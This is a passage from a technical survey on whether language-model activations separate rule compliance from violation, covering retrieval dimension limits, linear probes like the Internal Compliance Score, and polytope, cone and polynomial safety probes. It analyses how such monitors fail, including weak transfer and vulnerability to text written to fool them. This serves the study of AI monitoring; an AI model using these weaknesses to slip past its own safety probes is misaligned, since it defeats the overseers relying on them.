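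Some families need many dimensions even when mistakes are allowed. Approximating the odd-number family with error ε takes more than (1 − 2ε) × 2ⁿ dimensions, where error is half the squared difference between the score and the ±1 verdict. For 24 flags and ε = 0.1, that is 13.4 million. Any kernel method would also need at least that many examples to learn one of these rules reliably to this accuracy. Someone who knew the form of the rule could find it from about thirty examples by solving equations. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro couldn't prove a similar bound for the plain error rate, and noted that a strong one would settle an old question in circuit complexity.

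*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) answers a question that this work left open, and describes natural classification tasks for which randomness greatly reduces the dimension. It also proves a lower bound for a broader group of methods, which turn classification into minimising a convex function of d parameters. If such a method does better than guessing, d must be at least the VC dimension, and for some families it must be exponentially larger. For the 24-flag family, the VC bound is 24, compared with 4,096 for hyperplanes.

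A small average error may not help a compliance monitor. If 1% of cases violate the rules, a detector that calls everything compliant has an error of 1%. The approximation results would be more useful if they limited the error on violations separately.

### The dispute over document retrieval

Search engines based on embeddings face the same mathematical problem. A model turns each document into a vector in advance and each query into a vector when it arrives. The engine then returns the documents whose vectors have the highest inner products with the query vector. Queries correspond to rules and documents to cases, and the table records which documents are relevant to each query.

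In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argued that this design has a basic limit, because the number of dimensions must be at least the sign-rank minus one. To find this limit, they left out the language model and optimised the vectors directly. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until the optimiser could no longer find vectors that retrieved every possible pair. They fitted a cubic curve to the results and extrapolated it to the numbers of dimensions used in real models.

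| Dimensions | Documents at which retrieval of all pairs fails |
|---|---|
| 512 | 500,000 |
| 768 | 1.7 million |
| 1,024 | 4 million |
| 3,072 | 107 million |
| 4,096 | 250 million |

They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best model got fewer than 60% of the right answers into its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the documents and queries together, answered every query in that version correctly.

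Too few dimensions can't explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found by direct optimisation that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version, and the full-length embeddings of the models they tested had at least 1,024. In theory, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, where k is the number of relevant documents per query. Here k is 2, so five dimensions are enough.

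Bangachev and colleagues reran the direct optimisation with up to 240 documents and traced the cubic curve to the training objective. The original experiment used InfoNCE, which pushes each relevant document's score above all the others, including that of the other relevant document. With a sigmoid objective, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no question, the number of dimensions needed stayed close to five as the number of documents grew. The extrapolated limits in the table therefore reflect one training objective and aren't limits on vectors in general.

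Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested real document vectors from 20 datasets. For each query, they used the documents known to be relevant to search directly for the best query vector. On nearly every dataset, these query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with a small model that has 768-dimensional vectors. Query vectors produced by trained models rarely retrieved more than 50%. The 95% result shows that the document vectors allow good retrieval, but it is weak evidence that they capture meaning, because random vectors with enough dimensions would also allow good retrieval when each query has few relevant documents.

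The trained models mostly failed to generalise. After fine-tuning on part of LIMIT, one model retrieved every right answer for its training queries but only 6.8% for new ones, although all the relevant documents had appeared in training. A model that keeps a separate vector for each token scored 99.8% on the new queries. Agarwal and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning closed much of the gap on LIMIT, so the evidence on fine-tuning conflicts.

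Agarwal and colleagues designed their own test, ANDOR, to be harder. In each query, a shopper asks for a product that meets seven to nine requirements, each with several acceptable values, such as black, cream or brown for the colour. The researchers fine-tuned a model that can produce either one vector or many from the same network. With many vectors, it found about twice as many of the right products in its top two results as with one, and 62% more in its top 100. They see this as strong evidence that the two kinds of representation differ fundamentally in what they can express. But each test query has exactly two matching products, so five dimensions are again enough for single vectors to represent which products match which queries. The model may have done worse with one vector because that representation is harder to learn.

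Wikum and colleagues prove that a search task can be hard to learn even when a small neural network can solve it. In their artificial task, which documents are relevant depends on whether hidden keyword counts are odd or even. A small network can compute perfect query vectors, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data requires exponentially many averages to do better than chance. Common forms of gradient descent are methods of this kind under some conditions on precision and batch size.

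For compliance, the corresponding difficulty arises when a system must derive a hyperplane from the text of a rule. Fitting a probe to labelled cases avoids this, but the shop then needs new labelled cases each time it adopts a rule that isn't on its list.

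## The view that trained language models already hold the verdict as a direction

If a shop's language model already represents violations along one direction in its activations, the shop needs few labelled cases to fit a new boundary. People usually expect such a direction because of the linear representation hypothesis. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularized the term in 2022 with their version of the hypothesis, which is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

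### Versions of the hypothesis

Under the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, all the features a network uses are directions, while under the weak version only some need to be. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. Almost nothing could refute the weak version, and it offers little guidance on compliance, because a model can have a direction for sentiment without having one for compliance with a refund policy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore argue that anyone claiming linearity should specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data.

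Kiho Park and colleagues proposed more precise versions in 2024, based on pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". For compliance, a pair could be two transcripts that are the same except that one contains a violation.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Subspace | All the pairs for a concept lie in a shared subspace |
| Measurement | A linear probe can detect the concept |
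| Intervention | Adding a vector to the activations changes the concept |

A compliance boundary needs only the measurement version of the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that measurement and intervention, which researchers often treat as interchangeable, involve different mathematical objects that respond differently to a change of coordinates.

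In the refund rule, let a be 1 for a large refund and b be 1 for approval, with 0 otherwise. Approving a large refund makes it compliant and moves (a, b) by (0, 1), which is at 45 degrees to the probe's weights, (−1, 1). If the representation instead encodes approval as 0 or 10, the move becomes (0, 10) and the equivalent weights become (−1, 0.1). The probe gives the same verdicts, but its weights are now at 84 degrees to the move. An accurate probe can therefore be a poor guide to which way to push the activations.

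Language models probably have enough capacity to hold a verdict as a direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between features that a model represents linearly and features that a linear readout can recover. Even if features must meet both conditions, a model can store exponentially many of them relative to its number of neurons, as long as few are active at once. This capacity doesn't guarantee that training produces a direction for a particular rule set.

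### Why the last layer is linear

There is one place where a linear boundary has to exist if the model can state the verdict. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, write the probability of token y after text x as

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Z(x),

where f(x) is the final activation, g(y) is the token's vector, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

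Suppose the text ends by asking whether a case complies, and the model must answer "yes" or "no". Dividing the two probabilities cancels Z(x), and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(yes | x) / P(no | x)] = f(x) · (g(yes) − g(no)).

The right-hand side is a linear score that is positive exactly when "yes" is the more likely answer. A hyperplane therefore separates the cases the model would call compliant from those it would call violating. If the model's answers are always correct, this hyperplane is a compliance boundary. The score also reflects the model's confidence. It is 2.2 when the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, but only 0.04 when the probabilities are 51% and 49%.

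The argument covers any rule set, including the shop's two rules, even though no hyperplane on the four conditions can separate compliance with them from violation. If a model answers correctly on the four cases in the midpoint test, its earlier layers must have moved their representations so that the two midpoints no longer coincide. Linearity in the last layer is therefore equivalent to the model being able to give the verdict in one token, and it doesn't make the verdict any easier to compute.

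A similar effect may explain a result in *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that the average difference between forbidden and permitted requests to an agent with a fixed policy corresponds to output tokens that a model would use in a refusal, such as "cannot" and "outside".

### What the argument leaves open

The argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, where many probes operate. Lee and colleagues point out that the formal results by Park's group and others have the same restriction, although researchers often cite them to support claims about middle layers. The evidence for middle layers is experimental. For example, sentiment probes tend to do best there and get worse towards the end of the network.

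The argument also applies only when someone asks for the verdict. A customer-service transcript normally ends without a question about compliance, so the model only has to predict how the conversation continues. Marconato and colleagues consider whether the vectors for texts without this question already separate according to the answer the model would give if asked. They prove that, under suitable conditions, this separation exists either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. Whether it exists would then depend on what the model predicts, not on how one network arranges its coordinates.

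Unlike earlier results of this kind, this proof doesn't require the models to have the same number of dimensions. But it covers only the part of the final activation that affects the probabilities, so a verdict stored elsewhere in the activation could be linear in one model and not in another that gives identical output.

If a model can decide a case only by writing out several steps of reasoning, the last-layer argument applies when the model is about to state its conclusion. The activation at the end of the case, before the reasoning starts, may not separate compliance from violation at all.

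Conversely, activations can contain a linear signal that the model doesn't use in its answers. Sadhu and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B for verdicts on regulatory cases, and it was right 57% of the time. They then sampled five answers per case and used a probe on the same model to choose among them, which raised accuracy to 87%. Choosing by the model's own preference between the two verdict tokens gave only 70%. (The probe had the advantage of labelled examples.)

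### The Internal Compliance Score

That probe, the Internal Compliance Score, is the most direct test so far of whether models hold a verdict on written rules as a direction. Its main data come from OmniCompliance, a collection of cases from 20 regulatory domains that include US health privacy law, the EU's AI Act and Reddit's content policy. Each case originally contained a rule, a scenario and an outcome, such as a fine. Sadhu and colleagues removed the outcome so that the text wouldn't state the answer. For each domain, the method works as follows:

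1. Divide the pairs of compliant and violating texts into four parts, with 40% for finding the direction and 20% each for choosing the layer, setting the threshold and testing.
2. At every layer, take the difference between the class averages of the last-token activations in the first part, and scale it to length 1.
3. Use the second part to find the layer whose direction has the highest AUROC. Llama-3.2-1B, the main model in the study, offers 17 choices, including the initial embedding.
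4. Use the third part to set a threshold.
5. Project each test text's activation onto the chosen direction. A higher score means that the text looks more compliant.

Step 2 needs very little data. Average AUROC was 0.939 with ten pairs, 0.947 with twenty, and 0.952 with all available pairs. With all pairs, individual domains ranged from 0.863 for the EU's data-protection law to 0.997.

These figures are less impressive beside simpler methods.

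| Method | Mean AUROC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
| Internal Compliance Score | 0.952 |
| Direction that separates positive from negative film reviews | 0.914 |
| Bag of words (word frequencies, with order ignored) | 0.896 |
| Random directions, with the best layer selected | 0.714 |

Random directions do better than 0.5 because of step 3. With 17 layers to choose from, a random direction will probably line up with the difference between the classes at one of them, and the advantage carries over to test cases from the same domain. The film-review direction presumably does well because descriptions of violations tend to sound negative.

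Before the experiment, Sadhu and colleagues required the score to significantly beat the best simple method in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in 11. The activations contain more than surface features, since the score still reached 0.771 after the researchers removed the effects of vocabulary, sentiment, length and entropy, compared with 0.587 for random directions. But word choice and tone are enough to produce most of the 0.952 score.

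The directions for the 20 domains are also almost the same. One direction fitted to all the domains together had an AUROC of 0.953, no worse than 20 separate ones. Health privacy law and Reddit's content policy have few requirements in common, so a shared direction more likely reflects a general impression of wrongdoing than the content of either rule set. Consistent with this, deleting the rule from the text hardly changed the score.

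### Transfer to other data

A verdict direction would be more useful if it worked on kinds of cases that weren't used to find it. To test whether one does, Sadhu and colleagues pooled 11 datasets, left out one at a time, and fitted a single direction to the rest.

| Data left out of fitting | Internal Compliance Score | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| Professional standards in finance | 0.737 | 0.836 |
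| Professional standards in law | 0.549 | 0.865 |
| Professional standards in medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 |
| Seven safety datasets (average) | 0.718 | 0.693 |
| All eleven (average) | 0.728 | 0.728 |

Although the last row shows a tie, results differed greatly between datasets. The score was much better on OmniCompliance and much worse on legal standards, and it won on five datasets and lost on six. It needed about ten pairs from each dataset in the pool. With ten pairs in total, its average fell to 0.556, no better than random directions.

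On average, directions did not transfer between compliance and safety data. A direction fitted only to the four compliance datasets had an average AUROC of 0.55 on the safety datasets, which contain harmful requests and responses. A direction fitted only to the safety datasets averaged 0.48 on the compliance datasets, with 0.784 on OmniCompliance and about 0.3 on the standards for finance and law. An AUROC of 0.3 means that violations usually score as more compliant than compliant cases.

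Even the compliance datasets don't share a direction. The direction fitted to OmniCompliance scored 0.47 on finance, 0.40 on law and 0.60 on medicine. This method didn't find a general direction for compliance with written rules, though one may exist.

Thresholds transferred badly even between the 20 OmniCompliance domains. Using the direction from one domain on another barely reduced AUROC, from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of compliant cases in its own domain flagged more than a quarter of compliant cases in the new domain in the worst 5% of transfers. A hyperplane consists of a direction and a constant, and only the direction carried over. A company could therefore use a direction found elsewhere to rank its transcripts by risk, but it would need its own labelled cases to set the threshold. The score is also unreliable when people write text specifically to fool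 it.

### Probes for instruction-following

An instruction such as "answer in JSON" is a one-rule policy, and software can check many such instructions. Testing on these instructions avoids some of the problems with regulatory data, where the description of a case can reveal the verdict, but it also makes detection harder. The Internal Compliance Score reached only 0.628 on IFEval, a standard set of checkable instructions.

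Probes trained specifically on instruction-following do better, but they generalise poorly to new types of instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, combined various tasks with several types of instruction and trained linear probes to predict whether the model's response would comply. AUROC at the first and last tokens was between about 0.72 and 0.88 on held-out tasks, but close to chance on held-out types of instruction.

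Heo and colleagues raised compliance slightly by moving activations along the direction they found. The direction was more closely related to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or instruction, so it probably isn't a general representation of whether a response satisfies a rule. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) computed a separate vector for each instruction from activations with and without that instruction in the prompt. Adding these vectors improved adherence to constraints such as output format.

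Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a general direction across nine tasks, from counting characters to writing in a formal style, and didn't find one. On each of three models, a general probe trained on all nine tasks was 4 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the average single-task probe. Removing the information used by the general probe did little harm to most of the single-task probes. Probes for word counts and JSON formatting worked in the first few layers, while those for sentiment and topic needed later ones, which suggests that a single layer may not suit every rule in a mixed set.

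Rocchetti and Ferrara also concluded that models check constraints while writing and don't plan for them, because probe accuracy was about 50% before the response began and 85–95% once it was under way. But they fed the models a fixed set of correct and incorrect responses, many of which came from other models or from existing texts. Before a response started, the model's activations contained no information about which prepared text would follow, so accuracy near 50% was almost inevitable. Heo and colleagues' success at the first token only appears to conflict with this result, because they predicted how the model itself would respond.

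Newer evidence supports the view that a model's own behaviour can be predicted before it responds. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt that required JSON and a user who asked for plain prose. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction the model would follow, with a balanced accuracy of 97% (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes). A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%, so the activations improved the prediction considerably. The reported cross-validation didn't hold out whole types of conflict, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on new types.

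Three ways of finding the direction gave very different results in this experiment. The 97% came from a difference of class means corrected for correlations between coordinates. The plain difference of means, which the Internal Compliance Score uses, peaked at 81%, barely above the classifier that did not use the activations. The average absolute cosine between these two directions was 0.022, compared with about 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the two were nearly orthogonal. Even when a hyperplane can separate the outcomes, it may be misleading to speak of a single direction that represents them.

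The direction that best separated the outcomes barely changed them when added to the model's activations. On four conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 13% of intelligible responses. Adding this direction raised that to only 16%, while adding the average of four other probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. Yao and colleagues describe this difference between measurement and intervention.

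A compliance monitor must judge behaviour, which is a different task from predicting it. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user in these conflicts, and a probe could predict when it would. This doesn't show that the model represented which instruction it should have followed.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features don't fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature irreducible if it can't be broken down into lower-dimensional features that are either independent or never occur together. Using an automated search of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles. A model can find the day three days after Saturday by rotating three-sevenths of a turn around the circle, whereas the same step along a straight line would go past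 the end of the week. When Engels and colleagues altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the effects on the models' answers indicated that the models use them for this kind of arithmetic.

Researchers have since found other shapes. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists spirals for the numbers in two-digit additions and for the periodic table, and concentric layers for token position in an older type of network. These results refute the strong version of the hypothesis but are compatible with looser ones, since a circle lies in a plane and a linear probe can use both of the plane's coordinates.

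A straight line across a circle cuts off one unbroken arc, so it can separate compliance from violation only if the permitted values are next to each other on the circle. If a shop accepts late returns only from November to January, one line separates the permitted months from the others, although on a scale from 1 to 12 the rule would need two cut-offs. If the shop issues large refunds only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, no line across the circle of weekdays can separate the permitted days. A model could still have a separate direction for that rule, but the circle alone wouldn't provide it.

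Whether a linear probe works can depend as much on how a feature is described as on the feature's shape. In a 2023 experiment that Lee and colleagues recount, Neel Nanda and others probed a small model trained on Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62–75% accurate, but accuracy reached 99% when the probes tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Similarly, a probe for "approval is missing" might fail because the model represents the approval in some other way.

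Frequency in the training data seems to matter too. In work the survey cites, researchers studying two language models found linear representations for relations between words that often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. "Refund" and "approval" are common words, but a shop's own $100 limit probably appears nowhere in the training data.

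## The view that the compliant region needs several faces or a curved boundary

No single hyperplane on the four conditions a, b, c and d separates compliance with the shop's two rules from violation, but two together do so exactly. A case complies when b − a > −1/2 and d − c > −1/2. Each inequality defines a half-space, everything on one side of a hyperplane, and the compliant region is where the two half-spaces overlap. A region formed by overlapping half-spaces is a polytope, and its flat sides are its faces.

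Giving each rule its own face also keeps the margin from shrinking as rules are added. With two rules of the form "if a then b", the nearest case is 0.35 from the boundary. With 37 such rules, the distance is still 0.35 because each rule has its own threshold. Counting violations instead would reduce it to 0.08.

For any rule set on yes-or-no conditions, a polytope can separate compliance from violation, because one face can cut off each violating combination. But the number of faces can be enormous. If a rule requires an odd number of 20 conditions to hold, the polytope needs 524,288 faces, one for each of the 2¹⁹ even combinations. No face can cut off two even combinations, because swapping their values on a condition where they differ gives two odd combinations with the same sum. By the midpoint test, the face would then also cut off at least one compliant combination.

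### Shapes and logical connectives

How well a shape suits a rule set depends partly on whether it keeps its form when regions are negated ("not"), intersected ("and") or joined ("or"). The table shows which kinds of region always do, ignoring points exactly on the boundary.

| Region | Not | And | Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | yes | no | no |
| Box with sides along the axes | no | yes | no |
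| Polytope | no | yes | no |
| Region where one polynomial is positive | yes | no | no |

Reversing the inequality that defines a half-space gives the half-space on the other side, but two half-spaces usually overlap in a wedge. Two overlapping boxes intersect in a box, but the region outside a box isn't a box. Any type of shape preserved under both "not" and "and" would also be preserved under "or", because "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)".

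### Queries as boxes, distributions and cones

Researchers who work on answering queries over knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and their relations, have tried several ways around these limits. Their systems represent a query as a region and its answers as points in or near that region. Suppose the shop's database contains conversations. Let D mean that a conversation includes a disclosure, and V that it includes an identity check. The answers to the query "D and not V" are the conversations that violate the disclosure rule.

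Query2Box, which Hongyu Ren, Weihua Hu and Jure Leskovec published in 2020, represents each query as a box. For "and", it takes a weighted average of the boxes' centres and makes the new box smaller than the smallest of them. This only approximates the true overlap, and it produces a box even when there is no overlap. Query2Box has no operation for "not", so it could answer the example only if it had learned a separate box for "unverified". For "or", it keeps several boxes and measures the distance to the nearest one. Ren, Hu and Leskovec proved that representing every union of M non-overlapping sets of answers with a single region requires a family of regions whose VC dimension is at least M.

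BetaE, by Ren and Leskovec, also appeared in 2020 and adds negation. It replaces the box with a list of Beta distributions, each a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters. The curve for (1, 1) is flat. "Not" replaces both parameters with their reciprocals, so it turns (4, 1), whose curve is concentrated near 1, into (1/4, 1), whose curve is concentrated near 0. "And" takes a weighted average of the parameters.

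In the example, let the first distribution describe disclosure and the second verification:

- D is (4, 1) and (1, 1).
- V is (1, 1) and (4, 1), so "not V" is (1, 1) and (1/4, 1).
- With equal weights, "D and not V" is (2.5, 1) and (0.625, 1).

The result leans towards disclosure and away from verification, as it should, though less strongly than its two parts. Negating it to get compliance causes a bigger problem, because BetaE negates each distribution separately and so can't turn "and" into "or". The reciprocals, (0.4, 1) and (1.6, 1), lean towards "no disclosure *and* verified", but the right answer is "no disclosure *or* verified". Keeping "no disclosure" and "verified" as two alternatives, as Query2Box does with boxes, avoids the mistake.

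Özgür Özçep, Mena Leemhuis and Diedrich Wolter proposed cone semantics in the same year. A cone here is a region that contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. The overlap of two cones represents "and". The polar cone represents "not", and is the set of vectors whose inner product with every vector in the original cone is zero or negative.

This handles the example exactly if each combination of conditions has its own half-axis. Disclosure to a verified customer goes on the east half-axis, disclosure to an unverified customer on the north, neither disclosure nor verification on the west, and verification alone on the south. The disclosure cone D is then the north-east quadrant, and the verification cone V is the south-east quadrant. The polar cone of V is the north-west quadrant, which intersects D in the north half-axis, where the violations are. The polar cone of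 that half-axis is the lower half-plane, so a single straight line bounds the compliant region.

This approach needs many dimensions, because n independent conditions have 2ⁿ combinations and each dimension provides only two half-axes. Ten conditions need 512 dimensions. Some points are also classified as neither compliant nor violating. For example, a point to the north-north-east is neither on the north half-axis nor in the lower half-plane. Özçep and colleagues use such points to represent partial knowledge.

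ConE, which Zhanqiu Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, uses many two-dimensional sectors instead. It negates each sector separately, so it has the same difficulty as BetaE with a negated "and".

### The Safety Polytope

These systems learn where to place entities, whereas a monitor has to use the activations a language model already has. Chen and colleagues fitted a polytope to such activations. They passed the activation at a text's last token through an encoder, which multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds a constant to each coordinate and sets negative results to zero. This gives a vector f of 16,384 features. The text counts as safe if φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for all K faces, where the weights φₖ and the threshold ξₖ of each face are learned together with the encoder.

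Let sₖ = φₖ · f − ξₖ, which is positive when the text is on the wrong side of face k. The main part of the loss is:

- for a safe text, the sum over all K faces of max(0, κ + sₖ);
- for an unsafe text, max(0, κ − s_z), where z is the one face assigned to that text.

The constant κ sets how far from each face the texts should be. Suppose κ = 1 and a text has scores of −2, −0.5 and 0.3 on three faces. If the text is safe, the loss is 0 + 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8, because it should be well inside every face. If it is unsafe and assigned to the third face, the loss is 0.7, because being outside one face is enough. The rest of the loss penalizes large weights and many active features.

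Training starts by assigning each unsafe text to the face it violates most. It then moves some texts at random to other faces they also violate, so that one face doesn't get nearly all of them. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that many faces rarely detected violations.

The faces are flat only in the encoder's features. The encoder sets negative numbers to zero, which puts creases in the map from activations to features, so a flat face in the features generally corresponds to a bent surface in the original activations. Even a "polytope" with one face is a neural network with 16,384 hidden units. Chen and colleagues report no classification accuracy for a plain hyperplane on the activations, so their results compare one bent surface with several.

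The data came from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled for 14 categories of harm. The accuracies below are for all categories pooled, and the multilayer network in the last column is about the same size as the polytope.

| Language model | One face | Polytope | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
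| Qwen2-1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

Extra faces added 0.8 to 2.0 points, and the multilayer network scored another 1.7 to 2.8 points higher. A polytope describes the safe region a little better than a single face does, but not as well as a less restricted boundary.

Chen and colleagues report a larger effect when they train on each category separately. They say average accuracy on Ministral-8B rose from 76.8% with one face to 82.5% with 40. But the detailed results in the same paper average 82.9% for one face and 83.6% for 40, a gain of less than one point. The polytope's reported accuracy and standard deviation are also identical for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B in eight of the 14 categories. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so some numbers were probably copied by mistake.

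Failed training runs may also exaggerate the benefit of more faces. For animal abuse on Ministral-8B, one face scored exactly 50% in every run, the score a classifier gets by giving every text the same label. On Qwen2-1.5B, one face scored 93.5% in the same category, higher than any larger number of faces.

The faces specialise to some extent, although training used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". In texts about child abuse, one face responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying. It is harder to tell how well the faces match whole categories, because Chen and colleagues measured the association between each face and each category, then divided the scores for each category by the highest of them. Every category therefore has a face with a score of 1, however weak the association.

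More faces also require more data. The learning bound that Chen and colleagues cite grows in proportion to K log K/γ², where K is the number of faces and γ is the margin, and it applies only if a polytope separates the data perfectly.

### Two planes, or one?

Uehara and colleagues argue that most of these faces are redundant. They replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few features in a large set. On Qwen3.5-9B, they give results for 13 of the 14 BeaverTails categories. They report that two planes were optimal for 12 of these, with accuracy between 95% and 99%, and that the other needed three.

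The paper gives no accuracy for one plane, although this result sounds close to a single linear boundary. When Uehara and colleagues started from random planes, they tried 2 to 7, 10, 15, 20 and 25 planes. With the sparse autoencoder, they grouped the unsafe texts into clusters, picked the number of clusters with the best silhouette score rather than the best accuracy, and used one plane per cluster. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it is undefined for a single cluster, and two was the smallest number this method could select.

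The result shows that two planes can be enough in these features, but not whether one would do as well. Earlier data from Chen and colleagues suggest that it sometimes would, since one plane did best for political topics on Ministral-8B and for animal abuse on Qwen2-1.5B. Two planes aren't always enough, however. For child abuse on Qwen2-1.5B, Uehara and colleagues got 83.3% with two planes and the sparse autoencoder, compared with 93.1% with five planes and random starts.

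### Cones around the unsafe texts

Uehara and colleagues also tried curved faces. Each of their constraints is a cone with a tip, an axis and an opening angle, and a text is unsafe if it falls inside any of the cones. For example, if a cone in the plane has its tip at the origin, its axis pointing east and an angle of 45° on each side, the point (3, 1) is inside it and (1, 3) is outside. A vertical line through the origin would put both points on the same side. At 90° on each side, the cone becomes a half-space, so training can produce either a curved face or a flat one.

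Curving the boundary made little difference to accuracy. On the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, switching from planes to cones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 points across the 12 categories with results for both shapes. A single model with 36 constraints for all categories scored 95.6% with cones and 94.0% with planes, but Uehara and colleagues attribute that gap to differences of scale. The planes' weight vectors varied in length from 4.9 to 17.3, while the cones' all had length 1.

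A failed experiment with cylinders supports this explanation. During training, 27 of the 36 cylinders shrank to a radius of zero, which left only the two parallel planes at their ends. This mostly flat model, whose weight vectors also had length 1, scored 95.0%. Most of the cones' advantage over the original planes therefore probably did not come from curvature.

### Polynomial probes

A polynomial probe produces a curved boundary by adding products of activation coordinates to a linear probe's weighted sum. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained polynomials of degree 5 to detect harmful prompts. They fitted a linear probe first and froze it, then added the degree-2 terms and froze those, and so on up to degree 5. Users of the resulting "truncated polynomial classifier" can stop after any degree and still have a working probe.

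The difficulty is the number of products. One of the models, Gemma 3 27B, has 5,376 coordinates, which form about 14 million pairs. Oldfield and colleagues therefore restricted each term of degree k to the form

λ₁(z · u₁)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(z · u₆₄)ᵏ,

where z is the average activation over the prompt and the 64 directions u are learned separately for each degree. This reduces the probe to about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for a linear one.

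The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on the test set of WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Language model | Linear probe | Degree-5 polynomial | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. On Qwen3, the gain was 1.85 points on held-out training data but almost zero on the test set, so the extra terms partly fit patterns specific to the training data.

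Some gains were larger. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for prompts about private information and for prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. On ToxicChat, a dataset from another source, F1 rose from 46.3 to 57.7, and the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%.

Oldfield and colleagues also tested a version that calculates the higher-degree terms only when the lower-degree score is close to the boundary. This version often matched the full polynomial with little more computation than the linear probe, so the linear part was enough to classify most prompts.

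A polynomial can't exactly reproduce the corner where two flat faces meet. Let u be positive when a case satisfies the first rule and v be positive when it satisfies the second, so the compliant region is the quadrant where both are positive. A polynomial that is positive throughout that quadrant and nowhere else must be zero along the edge u = 0, v > 0, and a polynomial that is zero on part of a line is zero on the whole line. Its sign changes across the upper half of that line, so it also changes across the lower half, which would make some cases compliant where v is negative. With continuous scores, a polynomial can therefore only round off the corner, but this doesn't matter for yes-or-no conditions, where degree 2 is enough for the shop's rules.

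### Probes that don't depend on the choice of coordinates

Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason to prefer polynomials to other curved boundaries. Since models with identical outputs can still differ by an affine map, a probe that succeeds on one and has no equivalent on the other partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They therefore ask which families of continuous probes meet three requirements:

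1. If a probe is in the family, so is the same probe after any invertible affine change of coordinates.
2. Sums and multiples of probes in the family are also in the family.
3. The family has finite dimension, so a limited number of weights specifies any probe in it.

A finite-dimensional family of probes that is closed under shifting and rescaling x has been proved to contain either only the zero probe or exactly the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes, including a constant, are the family of degree 1. An exponential such as eˣ can't belong to such a family because rescaling x gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so the family would need infinitely many dimensions. A polynomial family must include all the lower degrees because shifting x produces them. For example, shifting x² by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1.

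A probe restricted to a few chosen products fails as well, because a rotation turns the product of two coordinates into a mixture of many products. Lee and Kondor tested this on artificial data with 20 random changes of coordinates. They could rewrite a full degree-2 probe to give the same scores to within about 10⁻¹¹, but a probe limited to the same 50 products became far worse than always predicting the average.

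The theorem doesn't rule out polytopes. Any affine change of coordinates turns half-spaces into half-spaces, so it turns a polytope with K faces into another polytope with K faces. These polytopes fail only the second requirement, because adding the scores of two of them doesn't generally give the score of another one with K faces. That requirement is a convenient way to define a simple probe, but it doesn't follow from the symmetry of the models. The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have different symmetries.

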